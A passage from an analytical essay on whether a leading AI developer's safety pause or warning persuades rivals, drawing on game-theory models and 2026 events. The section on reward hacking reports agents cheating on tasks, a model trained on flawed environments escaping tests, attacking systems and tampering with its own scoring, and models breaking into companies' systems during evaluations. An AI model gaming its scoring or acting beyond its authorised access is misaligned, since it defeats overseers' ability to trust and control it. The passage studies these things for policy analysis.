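An AI developer could similarly discover that a training method produces dangerous models, quietly drop it, and leave its rivals to find out for themselves. It has less reason to do this if a rival's accident could hurt it too, as one involving loss of control might. Rivals at least learn from a public slowdown that something is wrong, but unless the developer identifies the method at fault, they can't judge whether they share the problem. Akcigit and Liu propose that an outside body collect regular payments from both firms and use the money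 to reward whichever firm promptly reports a dead end.

### When the rival's own test finds nothing

A rival that hears a warning can test its own model. If the test finds nothing, the result conflicts with the warning. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) work out how to weigh the two.

In their model, each of two developers has a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. A correlation parameter, ρ, runs from 0, where the safety of each technology is independent of the other's, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe. If the leader's technology proves unsafe, the chance that the rival's is also unsafe rises from λ to λ + ρ(1 − λ). If the leader's proves safe, that chance falls to λ(1 − ρ). The difference between the two is ρ, so the correlation is the "chance that the hazard is shared" in the formula above.

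The rival's test never raises a false alarm, but it detects an unsafe technology only with probability β. The table shows what the rival should believe if λ is 20%.

| Correlation | Risk after the leader's technology proves unsafe | After a clean test that detects half of unsafe cases | After a clean test that detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

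A clean test brings the rival's estimate below its original 20% only if β is greater than ρ / (λ + ρ(1 − λ)). The test must detect more than 83% of unsafe cases if the correlation is 0.5, and about 98% if it is 0.9, which would be remarkable for a safety test of an AI model. A clean test is therefore a good answer to a warning about methods the rival does not use, but a poor one if the rival uses the same methods.

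Correlation also gives a developer a reason to let others deploy first. Suppose two developers' technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe technology earns 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one loses 5. Developers that deploy together split the gains and losses equally, while one that deploys first keeps 70% of the market when the other follows. A developer whose competitor is about to deploy can join it, or wait and learn at no risk whether its own technology is safe. Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 22%, or above about 26% if the first to deploy would keep 90% of the market.

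If each developer wants the other to deploy first, both might wait and learn nothing. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the two would sometimes earn more by deploying together. A leader that slows down also deprives a waiting rival of the demonstration it was counting on. The rival then has to improve its own tests, take the risk itself or wait longer.

The similarity that makes a leader's warning relevant to its rivals can also make them more eager to move first. For a given level of risk, a higher correlation between the developers' risks makes it more likely that both technologies are safe and will later compete directly, which makes a head start more valuable. Developers may then both deploy early even though both would profit from waiting, an outcome that Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

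The model assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, and that withdrawing it prevents further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The model is also about release, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their systems.

### Reward hacking across developers

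Outsiders can get some idea of the correlation for AI by giving the same tasks to different developers' models. Most of this research is on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work.

Cheating is widespread among AI agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts, and all seven cheated, five of them more than half the time. A prompt that emphasized valid results lowered the cheating rate by only about six percentage points. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models each tried twenty coding tasks three times, and on all but two of the tasks, at least one model tried to cheat.

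Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that two Claude models never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so in 13.9% of cases. The widest gap was in results that the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026, which covered 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

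| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | 0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9%, DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| *BAITBENCH*, August 2026 | 20.8%, Kimi K2.5 | 76.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The ranking of developers changes from test to test, partly because the tasks differ. One Claude Opus model never cheated in May's benchmark, and its successor cheated most in August's. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) concludes that whether agents cheat depends on the task, while their method depends on the model. No agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, but agents broke the rules in most runs of another task. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, nearly always did so by writing training data based on the test questions. OpenAI's models cheated less often, mostly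 by repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the best score.

A rival's model can therefore share the leader's general problem without behaving in the same way. A rival that tests only for the exact behaviour the leader reported may miss its own model's version of the problem. A short test can miss it too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often needed several games to find it. Two Chinese models never used it in that set-up, which may mean they were more honest or just didn't find it.

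Developers can apparently reduce cheating by their models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no clear trend over time across all the models it tested, but it did find a decline in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models. It could not rule out that the cheating had merely moved to harder tasks. A year later, *Coding or Cheating?* concluded that Anthropic's recent models no longer showed the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. In Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

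OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two developers that had paused some training that summer. Their models were the best on this measure by December, so a company that warns of a danger doesn't necessarily have the worst models. Their repairs may explain part of that result. A rival that had made no such repairs could be in more danger than the companies that warned it.

More serious misbehaviour also recurs across developers, although the evidence is thinner. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen their models break out of test environments much as OpenAI's had. It also described 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts depend partly on how often the institute ran each model.

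The public record is also incomplete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects reports of incidents involving AI agents. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), companies reported some of these incidents privately. A rival therefore can't conclude that a competitor has had no incidents just because it has read of none.

### Faulty training tasks and a shared supplier

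Reward hacking matters to this inference because it can lead to worse behaviour, and because its causes at first seem specific to one developer. Anthropic found that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. An environment is a task, or set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the model's attempts. A model can win some environments by cheating, including some that can't be won any other way. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

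Anthropic then tested the link directly by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before that training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much more dangerous behaviour, although ordinary training would contain a far smaller share of faulty environments. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of its incidents.

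Another developer won't have the same 80 faulty environments, but it may well have faulty ones of its own. Anthropic's trouble arose because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and because its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Any developer that expands its reinforcement learning as quickly faces the same pressure, so rivals probably share the process that creates these faults. A rival can check by auditing a sample of its own environments.

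Misconfigured tests affected several developers, although the problem had looked even more local and a rival could have dismissed Anthropic's July incidents as one supplier's mistake. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by an outside evaluator called Irregular, but Google confirmed this only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular had also run tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta caused breaches, and that Irregular acknowledged that the same security issues were behind the incidents.

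The competing developers depended on the same small supplier, so one company's mistake affected several of them. Such a shared hazard is easy to overlook because it doesn't come from how developers train their models. It is also fairly easy to remove. Irregular said it had notified the affected laboratories in late July and had since fixed every problem it knew of. A warning can also help developers find such hazards sooner. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and Anthropic reported its findings before the end of the month.

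The models did not all respond to this access in the same way. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, according to Sabin, whereas Claude models in several cases did not. Anthropic partly blamed its models. Google said that Gemini had behaved appropriately and that the episode was not a case of misalignment, according to Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业，四巨头模型越狱事故均出自同一评测公司* (2026).

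Google's distinction is partly fair, since a model that stops is safer than one that doesn't. But Gemini had already entered systems without authorisation, and good behaviour in three incidents is weak evidence of how other Gemini models behave under other pressures. Less than three months after Google's assessment, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

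## Why a rival that believes the warning may still press ahead

A rival that finds the same flaw in its own models that the leader found knows the warning is true and applies to its own work. It may still continue, because its decision also depends on what it would gain and how much of the harm from a disaster it would bear itself.

### The rival's decision rule

A rival that considers only its own interests continues if

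**competitive gain > added chance of disaster × the rival's own loss**

The gain is what the rival gets by continuing, such as new customers or a lead in the next generation of models. The added chance of disaster is how much the rival's own work raises the risk, so it excludes any risk that other developers would create anyway. The rival's own loss from a disaster can be much smaller than the harm to everyone.

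Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's gain from carrying on is 20 and its loss from a disaster is 200. It then stops if carrying on adds more than a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose also that carrying on adds a 20% chance if the leader has found danger, and none otherwise. In the earlier Bayesian example, the rival was 31% sure that the leader had found danger after an ordinary slowdown, and 69% sure after a hard-to-fake one. The added risk is therefore about 6% after the ordinary slowdown, so the rival continues, and about 14% after the hard-to-fake one, so it stops.

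The pause itself can change that answer. If the leader's absence raises the rival's gain to 30, the threshold rises to 15%, and the rival continues in both cases. If most of the harm falls on others and the rival's own loss is only 50, it continues whatever it believes.

| Gain | Own loss | Stops above an added risk of | After an ordinary slowdown (6%) | After a hard-to-fake slowdown (14%) | If certain of danger (20%) |
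|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10% | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| 20 | 50 | 40% | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| 30 | 50 | 60% | Continues | Continues | Continues |

A leader that hopes rivals will also slow down faces a trade-off, because a longer pause may be more convincing but also leaves them more to win. It can give up a lot of time to be believed and still be overtaken by a rival that believes it. At a 69% belief and a loss of 200, the rival expects to lose 27.6 by carrying on, so the hard-to-fake slowdown stops it only if it would gain less than 27.6.

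A loss of 50 is more typical of misuse. Legal liability, regulation or a loss of customers' trust would raise the rival's own loss. Executives who care about outsiders will also count some of the harm to them as part of that loss. If none of these applies, better proof of the danger won't stop the rival.

A leader's pause doesn't always make rivals speed up, though. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. Each starts by using half its computing power for capability research. If one lab cuts that share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%, although they have learned nothing new about the danger. With one fewer serious competitor, each is more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the first lab makes only a small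 cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three labs. In the model, one lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, while holding every lab to the same low share would reduce it to 6%. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario, so the comparison between the two approaches is more informative than the exact percentages.

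Safety research can also encourage labs to move faster. If a rule raised every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs in Gan's model would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. A rival could therefore take a warning seriously, do more safety research, and then speed up because development had become safer.

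### Stopping only if the other stops

Labs in that model choose their speed once. In *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms watch each other and respond. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears.

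A firm whose competitor has already stopped will continue as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster that development brings. If another month of work would raise profits by 3%, the firm continues when the chance of disaster is 2% and stops when it is 4%.

While the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because a leader that stops there knows that its rival will see the decision and then do best by stopping too.

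This gets harder if news spreads slowly, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware competitor advances, and the risk of disaster continues. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% per period, its competitor's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%, and racing brings disaster after one period on average. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current profit per period.

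| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops, and its competitor follows after two periods on average | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and its competitor never does | 0.7 |

In this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, but racing is still better than stopping alone. The firms can end up racing forever only if a firm takes more than 15 periods, on average, to find out that its competitor has stopped, and even then that is not the only possible outcome. If firms find out sooner, both stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may go somewhat too far while each waits for the other.

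Distrust does more damage. If each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees, the same example gives three zones of trust when the average delay is two periods.

| Chance that the competitor is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at the same moment, or both may race, but neither will stop first |
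| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely |

Trust must be well above the upper boundary before endless racing becomes unlikely. If the odds that a competitor is willing to stop are twice the odds at that boundary, the probability that two willing firms race forever could still be as high as one in four. At three times the boundary odds, it could be as high as one in nine.

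The boundaries are low in this example because racing is so disastrous. With a hazard 40% lower, the middle zone disappears, and a firm needs to put the chance at about 38% before stopping first can benefit it. A firm therefore needs more trust to stop first when the danger is milder. This is a problem for warnings about early signs of trouble, which leave the most time to act.

Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. They can still stop on an agreed date if news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If news arrives faster than that, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

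These results assume that stopping is permanent, but a training pause is temporary. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can restart, the threat of restarting could either prolong a race or help them stop earlier. A leader that pauses for six weeks gives its rival less assurance that it will stay stopped than the model assumes, but it can still respond if the rival races ahead.

The model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after development ends, a firm faces that risk whether or not it stops, and only the risk that further development would add gives it a reason to stop. Suppose the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year and another year of development would add 2 percentage points to the annual risk. If the annual risk is already 10%, the firm continues only if that year's work raises profits by more than 10%. If it is already 30%,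 the firm continues if profits rise by more than 5%, because it is less likely to survive to earn later profits. So a leader's warning that the next training run is dangerous gives rivals more reason to stop than a warning that the models already in use are dangerous.

### Racing, pacing and hidden models

AI developers can slow down and speed up again. In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same economists let two firms choose any speed from a full stop to a top speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only while the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. "Racing" means going at top speed, and "pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

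Whether racing or pacing can last depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing whatever the other does. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a firm gets from racing when it takes its competitor's speed as fixed. If the hazard is above it, racing can't last, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its competitor never does.

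Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist once both firms are doing it. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example from this range, a leader slows until its competitor catches up, then resumes racing. If the competitor races throughout, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. Even this difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a firm that cares only about profit keep racing.

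Even when pacing works, the leader first waits while the follower develops as fast as it can to catch up. From then on, both move at the speed of safety research. A rival that speeds up after the leader pauses may therefore be cooperating, but the leader can't be sure until the rival catches up. The leader also won't wait if safety research is too far behind, because it would give up too much growth while the danger continued.

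Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's undeployed AI models. In an extension of the mathematical model, each firm sees its competitor's progress only when the competitor deploys an AI model, some time after building it. A firm can use that delay to race in secret and build a lead that its competitor notices too late. The table applies the mathematical model's formulas to a case in which safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the hazard is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

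| Hazard | What can last if progress is public | Longest delay in deployment that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 periods |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing | Any |

Firms can tolerate more secrecy as the danger grows, because a secret lead is worth less if a disaster may soon wipe it out. When the danger is lower, even a short delay in discovering a rival's progress is enough to undo pacing. This is a practical problem because developers now use their strongest models internally before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

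Both models assume that the firms know how large the hazard is, so neither learns anything from the other's slowdown. The models show that two firms can race for strategic reasons alone, even when they agree completely about the danger. A warning adds learning by raising the rival's estimate of the hazard. A moderate increase may only move the rival into the range where both pacing and racing are possible. To make racing unattractive whatever the leader does, the warning has to convince the rival that the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

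The firms in these models also care only about their own profits. Developers that also weigh harm to the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

### When disaster drops out of the sum

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a rival may not become more cautious no matter how large the potential disaster is. In the paper, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

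Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. If anyone deploys, each player's expected loss from disaster is 20 (20% of 100).

| Who deploys | Prize | Cost | Disaster | Total for the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | +24 | −10 | −20 | −6 |
| Its competitor | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
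| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total for deploying first is 14 higher than for coming second, and the disaster doesn't change that difference because it appears in both rows. If the loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the totals would be −186 and −200, still 14 apart. In the decision rule, the player's own deployment adds no risk, because its competitor would create the same risk anyway.

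With these figures, a player prefers going first to coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from the disaster is 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

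Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a first strike avoids the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In the AI race, a player that waits is still exposed to its competitor's mistakes.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its competitor has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 85% and its competitor's at 75%, going first reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, that adds 10 to the value of going first, and a worse disaster adds more. A rival could therefore believe the leader's warning, conclude that the leader is careless, and race to deploy first. Conversely, a rival that thinks the leader is more careful has a reason to let it go first.

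The argument's weakness is that it compares going first only with coming second. If neither player deploys, each gets zero, which is better than −6. A player confident that its competitor will wait should therefore wait too, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his own the competitor is already accelerating.

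A believable safety slowdown changes the assumption that the leader is about to deploy, so Tan's result then applies mainly to a rival that doubts the pause or fears a third developer. In 2026, several developers were only months apart, so a rival that trusted OpenAI's pause completely could still reasonably expect another company to go ahead.

The result also depends on the winner taking almost everything and a disaster hitting both players equally. Tan's remedies weaken those conditions. In the example, a penalty of 200 for deploying an unsafe system, or a guaranteed 40% of the prize for the loser, would be enough to keep the players from deploying earlier than is best for them jointly. Tan accepts that no company could post collateral for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties would still help.

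### Developers' policies on pausing alone

Developers often say that they would slow down if others did, which is the position between the two cutoffs. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange that Fudenberg and Koh quote. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

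A company's promise to stop if everyone else stops is weak evidence of what it would do. While nobody else is stopping, the promise doesn't require the company to slow down, so a company that intends to race can make it too. The promise becomes informative when the others are close to stopping, or when the company spends money or political effort on getting them to stop.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required certain safeguards at each level of AI capability, and implied that the company would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy always had an exception if other developers pressed ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause on its own. The new version presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

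One of the rewrite's leaders, speaking personally, argued that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. For a long time, a developer may be unable to show that its models are safe but also unable to convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Pausing during that time would make it look alarmist and might help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. On this view, a company is also more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down if it is winning.

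The same person said that the old commitment had also distorted Anthropic's own assessments. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant a very damaging pause for the company, so staff felt pressure to conclude that it hadn't. This is a serious drawback of naming a trigger in advance, because it gives the developer a motive to avoid finding that it has reached the trigger.

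Some objected that the change would encourage other companies to weaken their promises. Others thought Anthropic had given up a powerful way to show that the danger was real. The reply was that no company would have kept such a promise if it required a great sacrifice, so it was better to admit this early. Anthropic also left open the possibility of pausing alone in the future. Within about six months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training without waiting for an agreement, though only for weeks.

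Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The clause makes most sense for misuse, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from an unprotected model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. If both companies run models that might escape, a disaster is more likely than if only one does.

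### Anthropic's case against a lone pause, and the replies

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published the essay *When AI Builds Itself*. Quartz (2026) identified the writers as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that people could lose control of the result.

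In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes an essay's arguments that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead also quotes Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Fortune (2026), the essay's condition was that several well-resourced labs in several countries agree to stop on the same terms.

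A pause does transfer some of the lead to rivals, but the argument leaves out what they might learn from it. Under the decision rule, a lone pause can stop a rival if it raises the rival's estimate of the danger enough to outweigh the extra gain. The essay's warning also concerned a hazard that Anthropic said had not yet arrived. A pause to deal with a fault the company has already found would give rivals something specific to look for in their own models.

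The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing that recursive self-improvement in software would produce an autonomous, all-powerful AI. A rival that shares this view has no reason to join even a verified pause, because it sees no added risk to avoid. The title of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* indicates that others had similar doubts.

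Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the timing of Anthropic's call, noting that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A company about to sell shares may want to look responsible, and a conditional offer lets it do so without losing any revenue. But telling future shareholders that it might halt its most valuable work carries some commercial risk.

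Jeremy Howard raised a different objection in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He sarcastically proposed that Anthropic let everyone except itself use its best model for frontier research, and said the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. But competitors could use the model to build a better one. Howard was right, though, that a leader has choices between racing and a full pause, and that Anthropic had kept an advantage it considered dangerous for others to have.

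Appeals for a joint pause have a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The institute's *Statement* (2026), a response to Anthropic's essay, says that nobody heeded the letter. Felstead attributes this to the coordination problem, because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. But some may have thought the danger too small or too distant, and we can't tell from the letter's failure which reason mattered more.

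Fudenberg and Koh note that by September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had voiced support for Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits might still reduce the risk by improving safety work.

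American competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead adds that a safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to hear one. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The terms needed to maintain a pause, such as firm commitments, duties to notify others and penalties for cheating, would help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

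The legal risk depends on how developers coordinate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. A formal agreement to do this would carry high legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, as when a rival sees a leader slow down, concludes that the danger is real and stops without making any commitment to others.

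## Showing rivals the evidence

Rivals can learn from a slowdown alone that something may be wrong, but not what it is. To tell them more, the leader has to share test results, incident logs or details of the training method at fault. Rivals can trust such evidence more than a bare warning because the leader would struggle to fake a log that stands up to inspection, though it could easily withhold one.

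### When silence counts against the leader

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know how good their products are. A seller can keep quiet, but buyers can verify whatever it reveals. Sellers with the best products therefore reveal their quality. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has something worse, which gives the best of the remaining sellers a reason to reveal their quality too. This continues until only sellers with the worst products are silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is one of the worst.

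The same reasoning applies to a leader that wants its rivals to slow down. Suppose its evidence could show a danger anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If rivals took silence to mean an average danger of 0.5, any leader with evidence of a danger above 0.5 would publish it. Rivals would then take silence to mean an average of 0.25, so leaders with evidence of a danger above 0.25 would publish too, and the threshold would keep halving toward zero. By this reasoning, rivals should ignore a leader that claims to have found a grave danger but shows them no evidence.

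That conclusion is too harsh if publishing harms the leader. If the harm is as bad for the leader as a drop of 0.2 in the rivals' estimate of the danger, only leaders with evidence of danger above 0.4 will publish. The average danger among leaders who stay silent is then 0.2.

The leader may also have nothing it can show, for example because its engineers are worried by behaviour they can't yet reproduce. If rivals think there is a 50% chance of this, leaders publish only evidence that puts the danger above about 0.41, and rivals put the danger at about 0.41 when a leader is silent. Rivals learn much less from silence in this case, because it may only mean that the leader's tests are poor.

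The argument also assumes that the audience knows what the sender wants it to believe. Buyers know that every seller wants to look good, but an AI developer may want its rivals to think a hazard is serious while its customers and regulators think it is under control. If such a developer keeps quiet, its evidence may be too weak to convince rivals, or it might frighten customers if released. A rival can't tell which, so it shouldn't treat silence after a slowdown as proof of a bluff.

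### Two developers with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the problem that even good evidence of an imminent danger may not lead to joint action, because competition can make rivals suspect the sender of exaggerating. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

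In one result, both laboratories set their thresholds for action too high because each fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce coordinated safety work. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for systems whose present state depends on their past.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each laboratory would lose 100 units from a hazard that a safety project would remove. A laboratory loses 10 units by doing the project if the other does it too, but 30 if it acts alone and falls behind. It will therefore do the project at any risk above 10% if it expects the other to join, but only above 30% if it doesn't. If both learn that the risk is 20%, they will keep racing if they were racing before, and continue their safety projects if they had already started them.

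In this example, evidence works better when the leader has already slowed down. The rival no longer has to fear falling behind, so its threshold drops from 30% to 10% and the 20% warning is enough for it to slow down too. This holds only if the chance to overtake doesn't tempt the rival more than the leader's slowdown reassures it.

The paper's other main result is that a laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning seem more severe, can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares. For example, suppose a dangerous model gives an alarming result in half of all tests, and a safe model does so in a tenth of them. A rival that initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous sees two alarming results.

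| What the leader publishes | Rival's belief in danger |
|---|---|
| Two alarming results, which the rival believes are the only two tests | 74% |
| Two alarming results, which the rival thinks the leader picked from ten tests | 29% |
| All ten results, of which exactly two are alarming | 2% |

The complete record in the last row includes the same two alarming results but points towards safety. The rival would also suspect a leader that really had run only two tests, so the rival's belief would stay at 29% instead of rising to 74%. The leader can avoid this by announcing its tests in advance and then publishing every result.

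The paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. A leader that exaggerates to such a rival can expect to be exposed within weeks. If the rival's models are a year behind, they may be unable to show the behaviour, and the leader could exaggerate for a long time without being caught.

A rival that is close to verifying a warning has the least to gain from it, since it would soon have found the hazard anyway. But even a few weeks' notice can be valuable if it arrives before a large training run. The leader can also help the rival verify the warning sooner by sharing the test, or by letting the rival's engineers try the leader's model, as Anthropic did when it included Google in the group that tested Mythos Preview.

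### What disclosure gives away

The details that make a warning useful are often the ones a leader most wants to keep private. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A full record of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for attackers. To judge whether it shares a hazard, a rival needs to know how the leader trained its model, which the leader would like to hide from competitors.

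Disclosure can also show rivals how far along the leader is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two competitors that each divide their effort between safety and performance, where a disaster would hurt both. It compares races in which neither competitor knows its own capability or its rival's, races in which each knows only its own, and races in which each also knows the other's.

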